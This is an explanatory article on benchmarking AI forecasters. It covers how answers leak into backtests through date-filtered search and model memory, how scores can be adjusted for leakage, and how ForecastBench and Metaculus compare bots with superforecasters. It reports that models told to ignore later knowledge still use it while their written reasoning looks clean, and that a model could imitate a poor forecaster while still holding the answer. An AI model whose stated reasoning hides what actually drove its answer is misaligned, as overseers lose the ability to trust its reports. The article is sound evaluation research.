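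If the appendix is right, the small model did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 62% on Daily Oracle's multiple-choice questions from 2024. The large models weren't trained on these questions, so they may not have used the same clues. In that case, the flaw would distort comparisons mainly when only one of the forecasters has learned to use these clues.

Writing questions after the events also leaves some questions out. If a company closes in early 2025, few later articles mention it, so software is unlikely to write a question about its revenue that autumn. That question would have been sensible in 2024, and the answer would have been zero.

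### Searches that return later information

Many backtests let the model search the web for pages from before the forecast date. Search engines can filter pages by date, but a page with an old date may contain information from after that date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, the researchers searched for pages from before the question opened and had GPT-OSS-120B rate about 100 pages for later information.

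| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with a page that strongly hinted at or gave the answer | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with a page that gave the answer | 41% | 55% |

The ratings matched human labels for 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

Several of the leaks came from pages that had changed after they were published. One question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a database first published in 2017, which its owners had updated with launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article. The article's text didn't reveal the answer, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Checking a page's own date doesn't always help. One page gave 2020 as its last update but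 described Finland joining NATO in 2023.

A page can also leak an answer through what it leaves out. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war. Such a timeline would have included one, so the omission is strong evidence that no war had happened.

To measure how leakage affects scores, El Lahib and colleagues took 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page with the answer. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with only pages that gave or strongly hinted at the answer (lower is better). These questions are the worst cases, and a real system would find the leaking pages among many clean ones, so leakage probably improves scores less in a typical backtest. But because clean pages improved the score by only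 0.002, some of the benefit of search in the earlier tests on past questions may come from leakage. Leakage could not have affected the live-market test by Alur and colleagues.

Backtests on older questions leak more because the web pages they use have had longer to change. For questions from 2021, 46% of Google's results contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

Even an unchanged page can leak information through its position in search results. When Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only after the Covid-19 pandemic began. Google was ranking the old pages with its present-day system. A simpler ranking method based on word counts avoids this, but the pages it finds may be much less useful.

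Databases can also leak later information because they often replace old figures with corrected ones. In 2002, the energy company Enron drastically revised its reported earnings for 1998–2001, and many databases no longer hold the original figures. A backtest that used the corrected figures would give the forecaster information that no investor had at the time.

### Outcomes in the model's memory

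A model may also have learned the outcome in training. Testers usually guard against this by asking only about events after the model's stated cutoff, but earlier tests showed that knowledge doesn't end neatly on that date. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023, about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year, and it answered that it knew of none. When the system prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, the model correctly answered that they had met in San Francisco on 15 November. This may have been a guess, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting.

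A model's release date is a safer limit because its weights cannot contain later information, although its system prompt still can. A published copy of the system prompt for a Claude model with a November 2024 cutoff reportedly stated that Donald Trump had become president in January 2025.

Using only questions from after a model's training cutoff leaves few to choose from. Developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them faster, so the period available for a backtest is shrinking. This tempts researchers to reuse older questions whose answers the model may remember. The model may also remember what people on forecasting sites predicted.

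Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) show in *The Memorization Problem* how much economic data a model can remember. They asked GPT-4o for past figures, giving only the name of the series and the date. Its monthly US unemployment rates from 1990 to September 2023 were off by 0.03 percentage points on average. Its daily values for the S&P 500 were off by 0.6% before the cutoff and 17% after it. When given a day's front-page headlines from the *Wall Street Journal*, the model named the right year 98% of the time for headlines from before the cutoff and 29% of the time for later ones.

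Removing names and dates from the text only partly prevents leaks. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues did this to transcripts of companies' calls with investors, GPT-4o still identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It identified 66% of calls by large companies and 31% of calls by small ones. A model that identifies the company and the year may also recall what happened to the share price.

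### The claim of superhuman forecasting

In September 2024, Phan, Khoja and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety published *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, which reported a backtest that led to a public dispute. Their system used GPT-4o with web search to answer 177 Metaculus questions. Its Brier score was 0.0999 before recalibration and 0.0934 after, compared with 0.0952 for the Metaculus crowd.

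The system beat the crowd only after recalibration, and then by only 0.0018, which is too small a difference to establish much with 177 questions. If the gap between their scores had a standard deviation of just 0.05 across questions, the average gap would have a standard error of about 0.004, about twice the reported advantage.

Critics also suspected leakage. Danny Halawi, lead author of the 2024 forecasting system described earlier, objected that GPT-4o knew about some events from after the cutoff the researchers had assumed. The system also relied on date-limited search, and although Phan and colleagues had added a filter to discard articles that obviously contained later information, such a filter can miss some. Paleka and colleagues add that it can raise scores by removing too much. If an article first pointed to the wrong outcome and its publisher later updated it, the filter removes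 the updated version, and the system never receives the original that would have misled a forecaster at the time.

Halawi then ran the published code on 324 new questions that opened after November 2023. The system scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. The new questions were evidently harder, since the crowd also did worse, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the original result came from leakage. But the system now trailed the crowd by 0.054, thirty times its earlier lead, which contradicted the claim of superhuman forecasting.

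### Telling a model to forget

Testers could reuse decades of old questions if a model could ignore what it learned after a given date. The simplest way to attempt this is to tell the model to do so in the prompt.

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of pretended ignorance with real ignorance. They gave nine models 477 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest model cutoff and 276 after the latest. The models answered once without restrictions and once when told to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023.

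Without the instruction, the average Brier score was 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones, which is about what always answering 50% would score. The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall. It closed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because training data contains so much about elections and wars.

The newer questions were not much harder for people. Metaculus users' early forecasts scored 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one. The models' scores also worsened at different times, depending on their cutoffs. On questions from the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1, which has an earlier cutoff, scored 0.204. On questions after both cutoffs, the two models scored about the same.

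The 52% may still overstate the failure. A model that obeyed the instruction perfectly would use no information from after January 2023. Its latest information would be at most about 16 months old when the older questions resolved, but more than two years old when the newer ones did, and older information makes forecasts worse. Metaculus users could read current news in both periods, so this difference does not affect their scores.

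Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal whether it followed the instruction. When the models had to reason step by step under the instruction, over 98% of their explanations didn't refer to later events, but the gap remained. It was 0.097 for the three models trained to reason and 0.067 for the other six.

Results also depend on where the instruction appears. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. They counted an answer as correct if it fell on the same side of 2.5% as the actual figure.

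| Position of the instruction | Correct, 1990–2010 | Correct, 2011–2023 | Refused, 2011–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 97.6% | 98.0% | 1 of 51 |
| User's message only | 98.8% | 66.7% | 32 of 50 |
| Both | 97.6% | 69.2% | 38 of 51 |

When the instruction was only in the system prompt, GPT-4o was as accurate after the imposed cutoff as before it. Its accuracy was 40% for quarters after its real cutoff, but there were only about six of these. When the instruction was in the user's message, the model refused most questions and did worse on the others. This looks more like ignorance, but Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that nobody can confirm it, because a model that still has access to the answer but imitates a poor forecaster gives the same output as one that has lost access.

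The wording of the prompt also affects how often answers leak. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the share prices of seven large technology companies a year ahead, from a date in the past. They counted a forecast as a leak if it missed the real price by less than 3% of the starting price. When the prompt only told GPT-4o to suppose that it was the earlier date, 87% of its forecasts leaked. Adding that it must not use later information cut this to 7%, but GPT-4o avoided the right answers by giving implausible forecasts, which differed from those of human analysts by $491 on average, up from $72. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's forecasts stayed closer to the analysts', but 44% of them still leaked.

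In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found fewer leaks when the prompt explicitly banned later information, and when the ban came before the question instead of after it. They then trained two small Qwen models to judge whether an answer contained anything from after a given date, which reduced leakage by 42 percentage points in one and 38 in the other. The measure counts later facts in the answers, so it would miss cases where a remembered outcome changed the model's probability without being mentioned.

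Models have the most trouble ignoring later events that affect an answer only indirectly. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told models that their knowledge ended in 2018 and asked when the Tokyo Olympics took place. The right answer was 2020, the planned date, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the games. Models switched to the older answer in 82.5% of cases when the question was directly about a later fact, but in only 19.2% when a later event had influenced the answer indirectly. Forecasting questions often resemble the Olympics example, since a model told to ignore an election result can still use what it learned about the policies that followed.

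Reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and o3 about 51%. Li, Wang and colleagues found larger gaps for reasoning models, but their test measured something different. Gao and colleagues offered two answers, and a model that remembers the delay can work out which one the tester wants. That is easier than working out what probability an uninformed forecaster would have given. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports further gains, again mostly on indirect questions, from prompts that make the model recall relevant knowledge before answering.

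### Frozen pages and filtered searches

Testers can keep later information out of searches by saving web pages before the questions resolve and letting the model search only those copies, which nobody can update afterwards. But a saved collection covers less than the open web, and each new generation of models needs new questions and new copies. The ranking of search results can also leak later information. El Lahib and colleagues explain that FutureSearch's system returns only saved pages but uses live Google results to order them.

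*OracleProto* keeps the live web and adds a filter. After a date-limited search, a second model checks each result for information from after the cutoff date before the forecaster sees it. The second model doesn't see the question or the answer, so its choices can't reveal the outcome. Four models answered 300 questions under three conditions and were scored from 0 to 100 (higher is better). One of the four, GLM-5, scored 45 without search, 56 with filtered search and 72 with only the date limit.

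Across the four models, removing the filter added 13 to 16 points. That is more than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of 27 model set-ups in the main test, so an unreported difference in filtering could matter more than the choice of model. Leakage accounts for only part of the gain, because the filter kept just 40–43% of the results and also discarded legitimate material such as schedules of future events.

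A later check of 10,000 filtered results found that 1.37% contained facts from after the cutoff date. Filtering by date can also fail if the recorded date of the outcome is wrong. For one question about a race in Monaco, the official resolution date was a day too late for filtering, so a report of the race was available on the last permitted day.

### Checking each claim

In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) check the forecaster's reasons as well as its sources. Their system, TimeSPEC, has a model search for older pages and write a draft forecast with reasons. A supervisor splits the reasons into individual claims and looks up when each first became public. If any claim is too recent, the model searches again and writes a new draft, which the supervisor also checks. The final forecast may use only the question and the claims that passed.

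The researchers measured leakage by weighting each claim by its influence on the forecast. A claim's influence is its *Shapley value*, the average change in the forecast's score from adding that claim, across every order in which the claims could be added. To get the leakage rate, they added up the sizes of the influences of claims that are too recent and divided by the total for all claims. If three claims have influences of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, and only the last is too recent, the rate is 0.04 / 0.20 = 20%.

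They tested three models on 1,942 questions that had resolved before the models' cutoffs. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-35B.

| Method | Leakage rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Date limit in the prompt | 5.2% | 0.195 |
| Date limit and self-review | 1.6% | 0.201 |
| Date-limited search | 13.1% | 0.146 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% | 0.161 |

Search improved the Brier score by 0.049, and TimeSPEC kept about 70% of that gain while removing most of the measured leakage. Search barely changed Claude Sonnet 4's score, with or without TimeSPEC's checks. On 827 questions from after the models' cutoffs, whose outcomes the models could not have remembered, leakage rates were 17–19% with date-limited search alone and 3–4% with TimeSPEC.

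This method checks only what the model writes down, but the model that produces the final forecast still has its memory. Li, Wang and colleagues found signs of remembered outcomes in forecasts whose reasoning looked clean. A low leakage rate is therefore a better sign that the stated evidence is free of leaks than that the probability is.

### Adjusting scores for leakage

Another approach is to estimate how much leaked answers improved a model's score. Testers often compare the model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff and attribute any difference to leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, August 2026) shows that such a difference can have another cause. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the earlier ones. The models could not have known the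 outcomes, but their background knowledge was less out of date for the earlier questions.

To separate leakage from fresher knowledge, Zhang and Stadie use a second model as a control. It must not have learned any of the outcomes, so its scores change only because its knowledge becomes less relevant. The estimated effect of leakage, *B*, is the amount by which the tested model's Brier score worsens from before its cutoff to after it, minus the amount by which the control's score worsens on the same questions. Then

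**adjusted Brier score = measured Brier score + *B***

Suppose the tested model scores 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.21 on later ones, while the control scores 0.19 and 0.22. The tested model's score worsens by 0.09 and the control's by 0.03, so *B* is 0.06. Adding *B* to 0.12 gives an adjusted score of 0.18 for the earlier questions.

This works only if, without leakage, both models would have worsened by the same amount on the same mix of questions. A control that is too weak to benefit from fresh knowledge hardly worsens, which makes *B* too large. A well-matched control had shown no significant leakage in a Qwen model, but the estimate rose to 0.055 when the researchers deliberately used the old GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control instead.

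If no suitable control exists, a tester can look for a sudden change at the cutoff, because memorised outcomes should stop abruptly there while background knowledge should fade gradually. This method measures leakage only near the cutoff, so it can't correct a score for a whole backtest. It also requires an accurate cutoff date.

A small leak can improve a model's score a lot. Zhang and Stadie assume that a leak moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way from what it would have been without the leak to the real outcome. This reduces the Brier score, where lower is better, by a fraction *w*(2 − *w*). Suppose the forecast without the leak is 40% and the event happens. A leak with *w* = ½ raises the forecast to 70% and cuts the score from 0.36 to 0.09, which is three quarters of the reduction that a full leak would give. The absolute reduction is largest when the outcome was a surprise.

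The researchers tested their methods by deliberately leaking answers. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on text that included invented news reports about the forecasting questions. The text was identical except that only one copy's reports stated the outcomes. With no reports on a question, the two copies scored about the same. One report improved the score of the copy that saw outcomes by about 0.01, and 64 reports improved it by 0.063.

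Among current models, GPT-5.5 showed the clearest sign of leakage. Its advantage over live forecasts made by earlier GPT-5 models on the same benchmark fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). Compared with other companies' models, the drop was only 0.034, which could be chance. Three other leading models showed no significant leakage at their cutoffs, but the smallest effects these tests could reliably detect ranged from about 0.05 to 0.11, and smaller leaks could still change a ranking.

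*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers another diagnostic, a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent accuracy comes from memorisation. The test does not remove the leakage.

### Models trained only on older text

To avoid leaks, Lopez-Lira and colleagues recommend either using models trained only on text from before the events being forecast, which cannot have memorized the outcomes, or asking about events after an ordinary model's training cutoff. Several research groups have trained series of models on text sorted by date, so that a backtest for 2015 can use a model whose training text ends in 2014.

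These models are useful for historical research, but testing them doesn't show how well a leading model forecasts. The small ones that Qian and colleagues tested scored near chance even on facts from before their cutoffs. Zhang and Stadie point out that a leak-free substitute for a leading model would need a cutoff before every question in the backtest, which would make it too outdated to represent that model. Developers must also date the training text correctly, which is difficult because web crawls mix old and new versions of pages.

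### Live tests

In a live test, the outcome can't leak because it doesn't exist yet. The model can search the open web with current search rankings, as it would when people use it. Paleka and colleagues recommend live tests for any final claim about a forecasting system, ideally by trying to make a profit on prediction markets.

Live tests have drawbacks besides the wait. By the time long-range questions resolve, developers have often replaced the model. Researchers cannot repeat the test on a newer model under the same conditions, because the outcomes are known and the web has changed. A better score in a later round may therefore only mean that the questions were easier. A live test that stops early can also be skewed towards questions that resolve quickly, as in the example of the ministers.

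Recorded live forecasts remain useful after the questions resolve. Zhang and Stadie could test GPT-5.5 for leakage because ForecastBench had saved predictions that earlier models made before anyone knew the answers.

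## ForecastBench: models against superforecasters

ForecastBench, the source of those saved predictions, is a live test that began in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, runs it to compare language models with *superforecasters*, people selected for their outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe the test's original design in *ForecastBench*.

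A new round starts every two weeks. Software picks the questions ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people in rounds that include human forecasters. AI teams receive the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, so they have less time to game the test. Software scores the forecasts each night as questions resolve. A new system joins the main leaderboard after 50 days, because rankings based on fewer days are unreliable.

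Each round now has 250 questions of each of two kinds:

| | Dataset questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Series such as economic figures, share prices, counts of riots and Wikipedia tables | Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative |
| Example | Will there be more riots in the Philippines in the 30 days before 27 December than the past year's average? | Will a human set foot on Mars by 2030? |
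| Forecasts per question | Up to eight, for dates from a week to ten years ahead | One |

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) introduced two leaderboards. The *baseline* board covers models as their developers release them, without news, tools or extra training. The *tournament* board allows all three, and its prompts include the market price.

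### Forecasts without the current price

Baseline prompts include the latest value of a data series but no market price, so the market questions on this leaderboard measure how well models forecast from the question and their training alone.

One question in the round of 28 September 2025 was whether hostilities between Pakistan and India would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties between 2 June and 30 September. With two days left, anyone who followed the news had a good idea of the total. A model without news could forecast nearly as well only by reasoning that the total had probably not reached 100, since the question was still open.

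ForecastBench runs its own models on the same market questions with and without the market price. Dominus (2026) compared these runs in *The Copier Line*, using data up to August 2026. The median run scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. These scores correspond to Brier scores of about 0.235 and 0.102. Including the price improved the score in 29 of the 30 runs.

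Without current information, the typical model did barely better than someone who answered 50% every time. Half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, so traders considered them nearly settled, and a model without news often couldn't tell which way. But the 0.133 difference overstates what news alone would add, because a price reflects the traders' judgement as well as the news, and a model can copy it.

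The prices in the prompts were also ten days old. Across 3,175 resolved questions, they had a Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.077 for prices on the day forecasts were due. Ten more days of information improved the score by about 0.008, a small fraction of what the models gained from having any price at all.

Models that aren't given market prices have been improving. Bastani and colleagues estimated in October 2025 that the best baseline score on market questions was falling by 0.036 a year (lower is better). The trend doesn't show whether newer models reason better or just had fresher knowledge when the Institute tested them.

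Current values made less difference to dataset questions. In the 2024 test, adding them left Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Brier score at 0.138, whereas adding prices improved its score on market questions from 0.133 to 0.107. Many dataset questions ask whether a figure will rise above its present level, and knowing the level helps little with that. (The market scores look good for a model without news partly because the 2024 test compared forecasts on unresolved questions with the latest price. A forecast of 50% on a question priced at 50% then scores 0 instead of 0.25.)

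News articles did not help in that test either. With current values and prices in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.122 overall without news and 0.127 with it.

Scores on the two boards aren't directly comparable, because the boards adjust for difficulty differently. But within the tournament board, Cassi's system, which was built on GPT-5 and o3, ranked above the Institute's own runs of those models in early 2026. The Institute's runs had prices but no news, so Cassi's searches and combined forecasts probably helped. The Institute has told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline board, which would end a regular source of evidence on forecasting without current information.

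### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and the latest models answered none of the same ones. Comparing raw scores would be unfair if one group had easier questions. In Murphy's test on ForecastBench questions, question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores.

For market questions, the tournament board measures difficulty by the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Software subtracts this from the forecaster's score on each question, averages the differences, and adds back the average difficulty of all market questions. Suppose that average is 0.10, and two forecasters have answered different questions:

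| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Own Brier score | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Market's Brier score on the same questions | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Difference | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Adjusted Brier score | 0.11 | 0.08 |

A's raw score is much better, but only because A's questions were easier. A did slightly worse than the market and B did better, so B ranks higher after the adjustment.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the Institute estimates their difficulty from the forecasters' scores. It uses a *two-way fixed effects model*, which treats each score as the sum of a forecaster's usual error and a question's difficulty, and finds the values that best fit all the scores. Suppose forecaster A scores 0.12 on one set of dataset questions and forecaster B scores 0.17 on another. A third forecaster answers both sets and scores 0.15 on A's questions and 0.22 on B's, so B's questions appear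 to be harder by 0.07. Subtracting 0.07 from B's score gives 0.10, which is better than A's 0.12.

This works only if the third forecaster is equally good in both rounds, but a language model may do worse in the later round because its knowledge has aged. If ageing caused 0.03 of the 0.07, B's comparable score would be 0.13 and A would be the better forecaster. The Institute limits this error by leaving out models more than a year past their training cutoff. The current values in dataset prompts should also reduce it.

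The Institute tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. The adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true order, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores.

### The Brier Index

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced a new scale for the leaderboard in March 2026:

**Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100**

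In the example with the market prices, A's adjusted score of 0.11 becomes an index of 66.8 and B's 0.08 becomes 71.7. A perfect forecaster gets 100. An index of 70 is the score of someone who gives 70% to every event that happens and 30% to every event that doesn't. It does not mean that 70% of the forecasts were right.

For a single question, the index depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, so it rewards exaggerated forecasts. Kučinskas and colleagues first described it as strictly proper, then corrected the description after readers objected. The incentive to exaggerate nearly disappears over many independent questions. The Institute converts each forecaster's average Brier score, not the individual scores, so the index ranks forecasters in the same order as Brier scores do.

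Index scores from different months are harder to compare. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, even though their forecasts dated from 2024. Dominus traced the fall to a 37% rise in the average difficulty that the software adds back to everyone's score.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

The next table gives overall scores, which count market and dataset questions equally. Brier scores are in brackets where the Institute published them.

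| Date | Superforecasters | Best AI system | Gap in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test, 2024 | 69.0 (0.096) | 65.1 (0.122), Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.9 |
| October 2025 | 71.5 (0.081) | 68.2 (0.101), GPT-4.5 | 3.3 |
| March 2026 | 70.6 (0.086) | 67.9 (0.103), Cassi and Grok 4.20 | 2.7 |
| Autumn 2026 | 68.9 | 68.8 | 0.1 |

In the first test, people and models answered the same 200 questions, so the scores needed no adjustment. The scores in the later rows are adjusted. The autumn figures come from *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), which also gives scores of 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning.

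In early 2026, Bastani and colleagues reported a gap of 0.017 in Brier score between the best AI systems and superforecasters, about one year of progress at the recent rate. They extended the trend in a straight line and expected the AI systems to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from January 2026 to November 2027. After the scale changed in March, the estimate moved to May 2027. A trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other, so neither date was very reliable.

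In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For each system, it calculated a *p-value*, the probability that the system would trail the superforecasters by at least the observed amount if the two were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

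These values don't establish that the systems are as good as the superforecasters. If the errors follow a bell curve, a p-value of 0.14 means that the superforecasters led by about 1.1 standard errors. That result is as consistent with a true lead twice that size as with no lead. Cassi's 0.41 corresponds to a lead of only about 0.2 standard errors, which is stronger evidence that any difference is small. The Institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with outperformance.

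AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. On market questions, Cassi's 10 May entry overtook the superforecasters on 29 June and led by 76.6 to 75.6 in August. This lead is well within the margin of error. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August, and Dominus's confidence interval for their score corresponds to about 73 to 80 on the index. Together, those 57 questions carry as much weight in the overall score as 521 dataset questions.

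When there are many entries, the best one was probably lucky. If 20 equally good systems had independent errors with a standard deviation of one index point, the top score would exceed their true level by about 1.9 points on average. Systems in the same round answer the same questions, so their errors are correlated and the effect is probably smaller. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a superforecaster raised this concern before the July result. In that survey, the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat the human benchmark by 2028.

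### The dispute over the human sample

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, published the most detailed criticism, *Not So Fast*. The company objects that the Institute compared improving AI systems with a "snapshot" of people from July 2024. The Institute lists the same problem among its caveats and warns that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

Dominus checked part of that extrapolation. If forecasters find it easier to beat the market when the price is near 50%, a group that received more of those questions would have an advantage. Correcting for the mix of prices changed the superforecasters' adjusted Brier score by only 0.0006, in their favour. The check did not cover the dataset questions or the possibility that markets have become more accurate since 2024. If they have, the adjustment understates how well today's systems perform.

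Giving a new system the old questions also avoids the extrapolation. Alur and colleagues did this and found their system statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It scored 0.108 on two resolved rounds, compared with 0.111 for the superforecaster median. But this was a backtest, so leakage could have helped the system. *AI forecasting in 2026* does not treat the result as conclusive and calls for more live tests.

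Good Judgment also argues in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the 2024 survey did not show superforecasters at their best, because they worked under severe time constraints and not in teams. The claim about teams is too strong. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days, gave each of them 20 questions, and about halfway through let them see one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss the questions. Still, each question received only about eight forecasts, whereas even a basic Good Judgment project uses at least 16 people per question and lets them update as news arrives.

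Comparing models with the superforecasters' median favours the humans. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 announcement pointed out that it compared single models with the median of a group, which is usually more accurate than any one member. This objection is weaker for systems such as Cassi's, which combine several forecasts of their own. Still, the leaderboard probably makes an AI system look worse than it would in a direct comparison with a single superforecaster.

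### Data-heavy questions

Half of the overall score comes from questions about data series. For these, a system with search tools can quickly collect long records and calculate how often similar changes have occurred. Good Judgment argues that these questions favour AI and that developers can now prepare for them, because the sources and wording are public. It adds that some market questions are similar. Two of the Institute's examples were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

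The Institute agrees that models may have an advantage on dataset questions, which is why it considered Cassi's lead on market questions important. In late 2025, not every system had this advantage. Murphy compared systems with a method that uses only historical base rates for each kind of dataset question. On the questions each system had answered, Grok 4.20 beat this method by 4.7 index points. Cassi's system did 1.3 points better than the method and Foresight-32B did 2.3 points worse, but neither difference was statistically significant.

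The larger disagreement is about how far results on these questions apply to other questions. Good Judgment expects human judgement to matter most in situations with little data, which are the ones its clients ask about. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he used to doubt that language models could compete with the best human forecasters but now thinks they are close. He argues that people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, while an AI system can do a week's research in half an hour. He works with an AI forecasting company, so both sides have a commercial interest.

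ForecastBench cannot yet show whether models forecast as well as superforecasters in general, because its questions all have yes-or-no answers and those that have resolved are mostly short-term. A system could match superforecasters at predicting whether a price will rise next month and still do worse at predicting how a war will develop over five years.

### A new round of human forecasts

In July, the Institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. If current systems answer the same questions, their scores will no longer depend on a chain of older models. The Institute also planned new dataset questions and *quantile questions*, which ask for a range of possible values instead of the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Good Judgment doubts that another single survey will be enough and proposes a continuing contest in which people and AI systems update their forecasts on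 questions chosen by decision-makers.

No results from the new round appear to have been published by early December. Harford reported in the autumn that the Institute was still collecting human forecasts. On 19 November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions. He had talked to people at the Institute, but the ForecastBench evidence he cited was still the July result.

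## Metaculus tournaments: bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus already has people and current AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, a comparison that ForecastBench is still preparing. In the programme that Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes, a leaderboard ranks major models that all use one fixed prompt, and developers enter their own bots in seasonal tournaments with cash prizes. Professional forecasters answer some of the tournament questions as a human benchmark.

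These Pro Forecasters, or Pros, are people with excellent records on the site who explain their reasoning clearly. Both the Pros and the bots can look up the current state of an event, so neither has to guess it.

### How the tournament works

In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. These included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. A new question opened to the bots every two hours, day and night, and closed after 90 minutes. Metaculus picked 99 of the questions largely at random, and ten Pros answered them. The Pros had three days for each question, while the bots could forecast only in the last 90 minutes of that period.

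As in any live test, the outcomes could not leak. The short window also stops bots from waiting for more news, and Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that bots cannot copy them. Bots can still use other people's forecasts, because some tournament questions come from the main Metaculus site (Metaculus, 2026) and some bots look up similar questions and market prices before they forecast.

Metaculus compares the ten Pros, as one team, with a team of ten bots. On a yes-or-no question, a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team consists of the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions that the Pros did not answer. Choosing them this way avoids favouring bots that were lucky on the questions used for the comparison.

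The bots compete against a team of Pros who see one another's forecasts, discuss the questions in comments and can use AI tools for research. The Pros whom Metaculus asked in 2025 said that learning to work as a team had helped them more than AI tools had.

### Peer scores and head-to-head scores

On a yes-or-no question, a bot's *peer score* is

**100 × ln(*p* / *g*)**

Here *p* is the probability the bot gave the actual outcome, and *g* is the geometric mean of the probabilities the other participants gave it. Suppose two other bots gave the outcome 45% and 80%. Then *g* is √(0.45 × 0.80) = 60%, and a bot that gave it 90% scores 100 × ln(0.90 / 0.60) = 41. The peer scores on a question add up to zero, so a positive average means a bot did better than the field. A bot's peer score can fall from one season to the next just because its competitors improved.

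The *head-to-head score* compares only the two teams:

**100 × ln(bot probability / Pro probability)**

The score again uses the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome, and it is negative when the Pros did better. If the bot team says 60% and the Pros say 70%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60 / 0.70) = −15 if the event happens and 100 × ln(0.40 / 0.30) = +29 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, the bots' error of ten percentage points lowers their average score by only about 2.2 points per question.

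### Results by season

Metaculus has published six comparisons of bots with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the most recent one. The p-values in the next table are two-sided.

| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
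| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | below 0.001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 | 0.935 |

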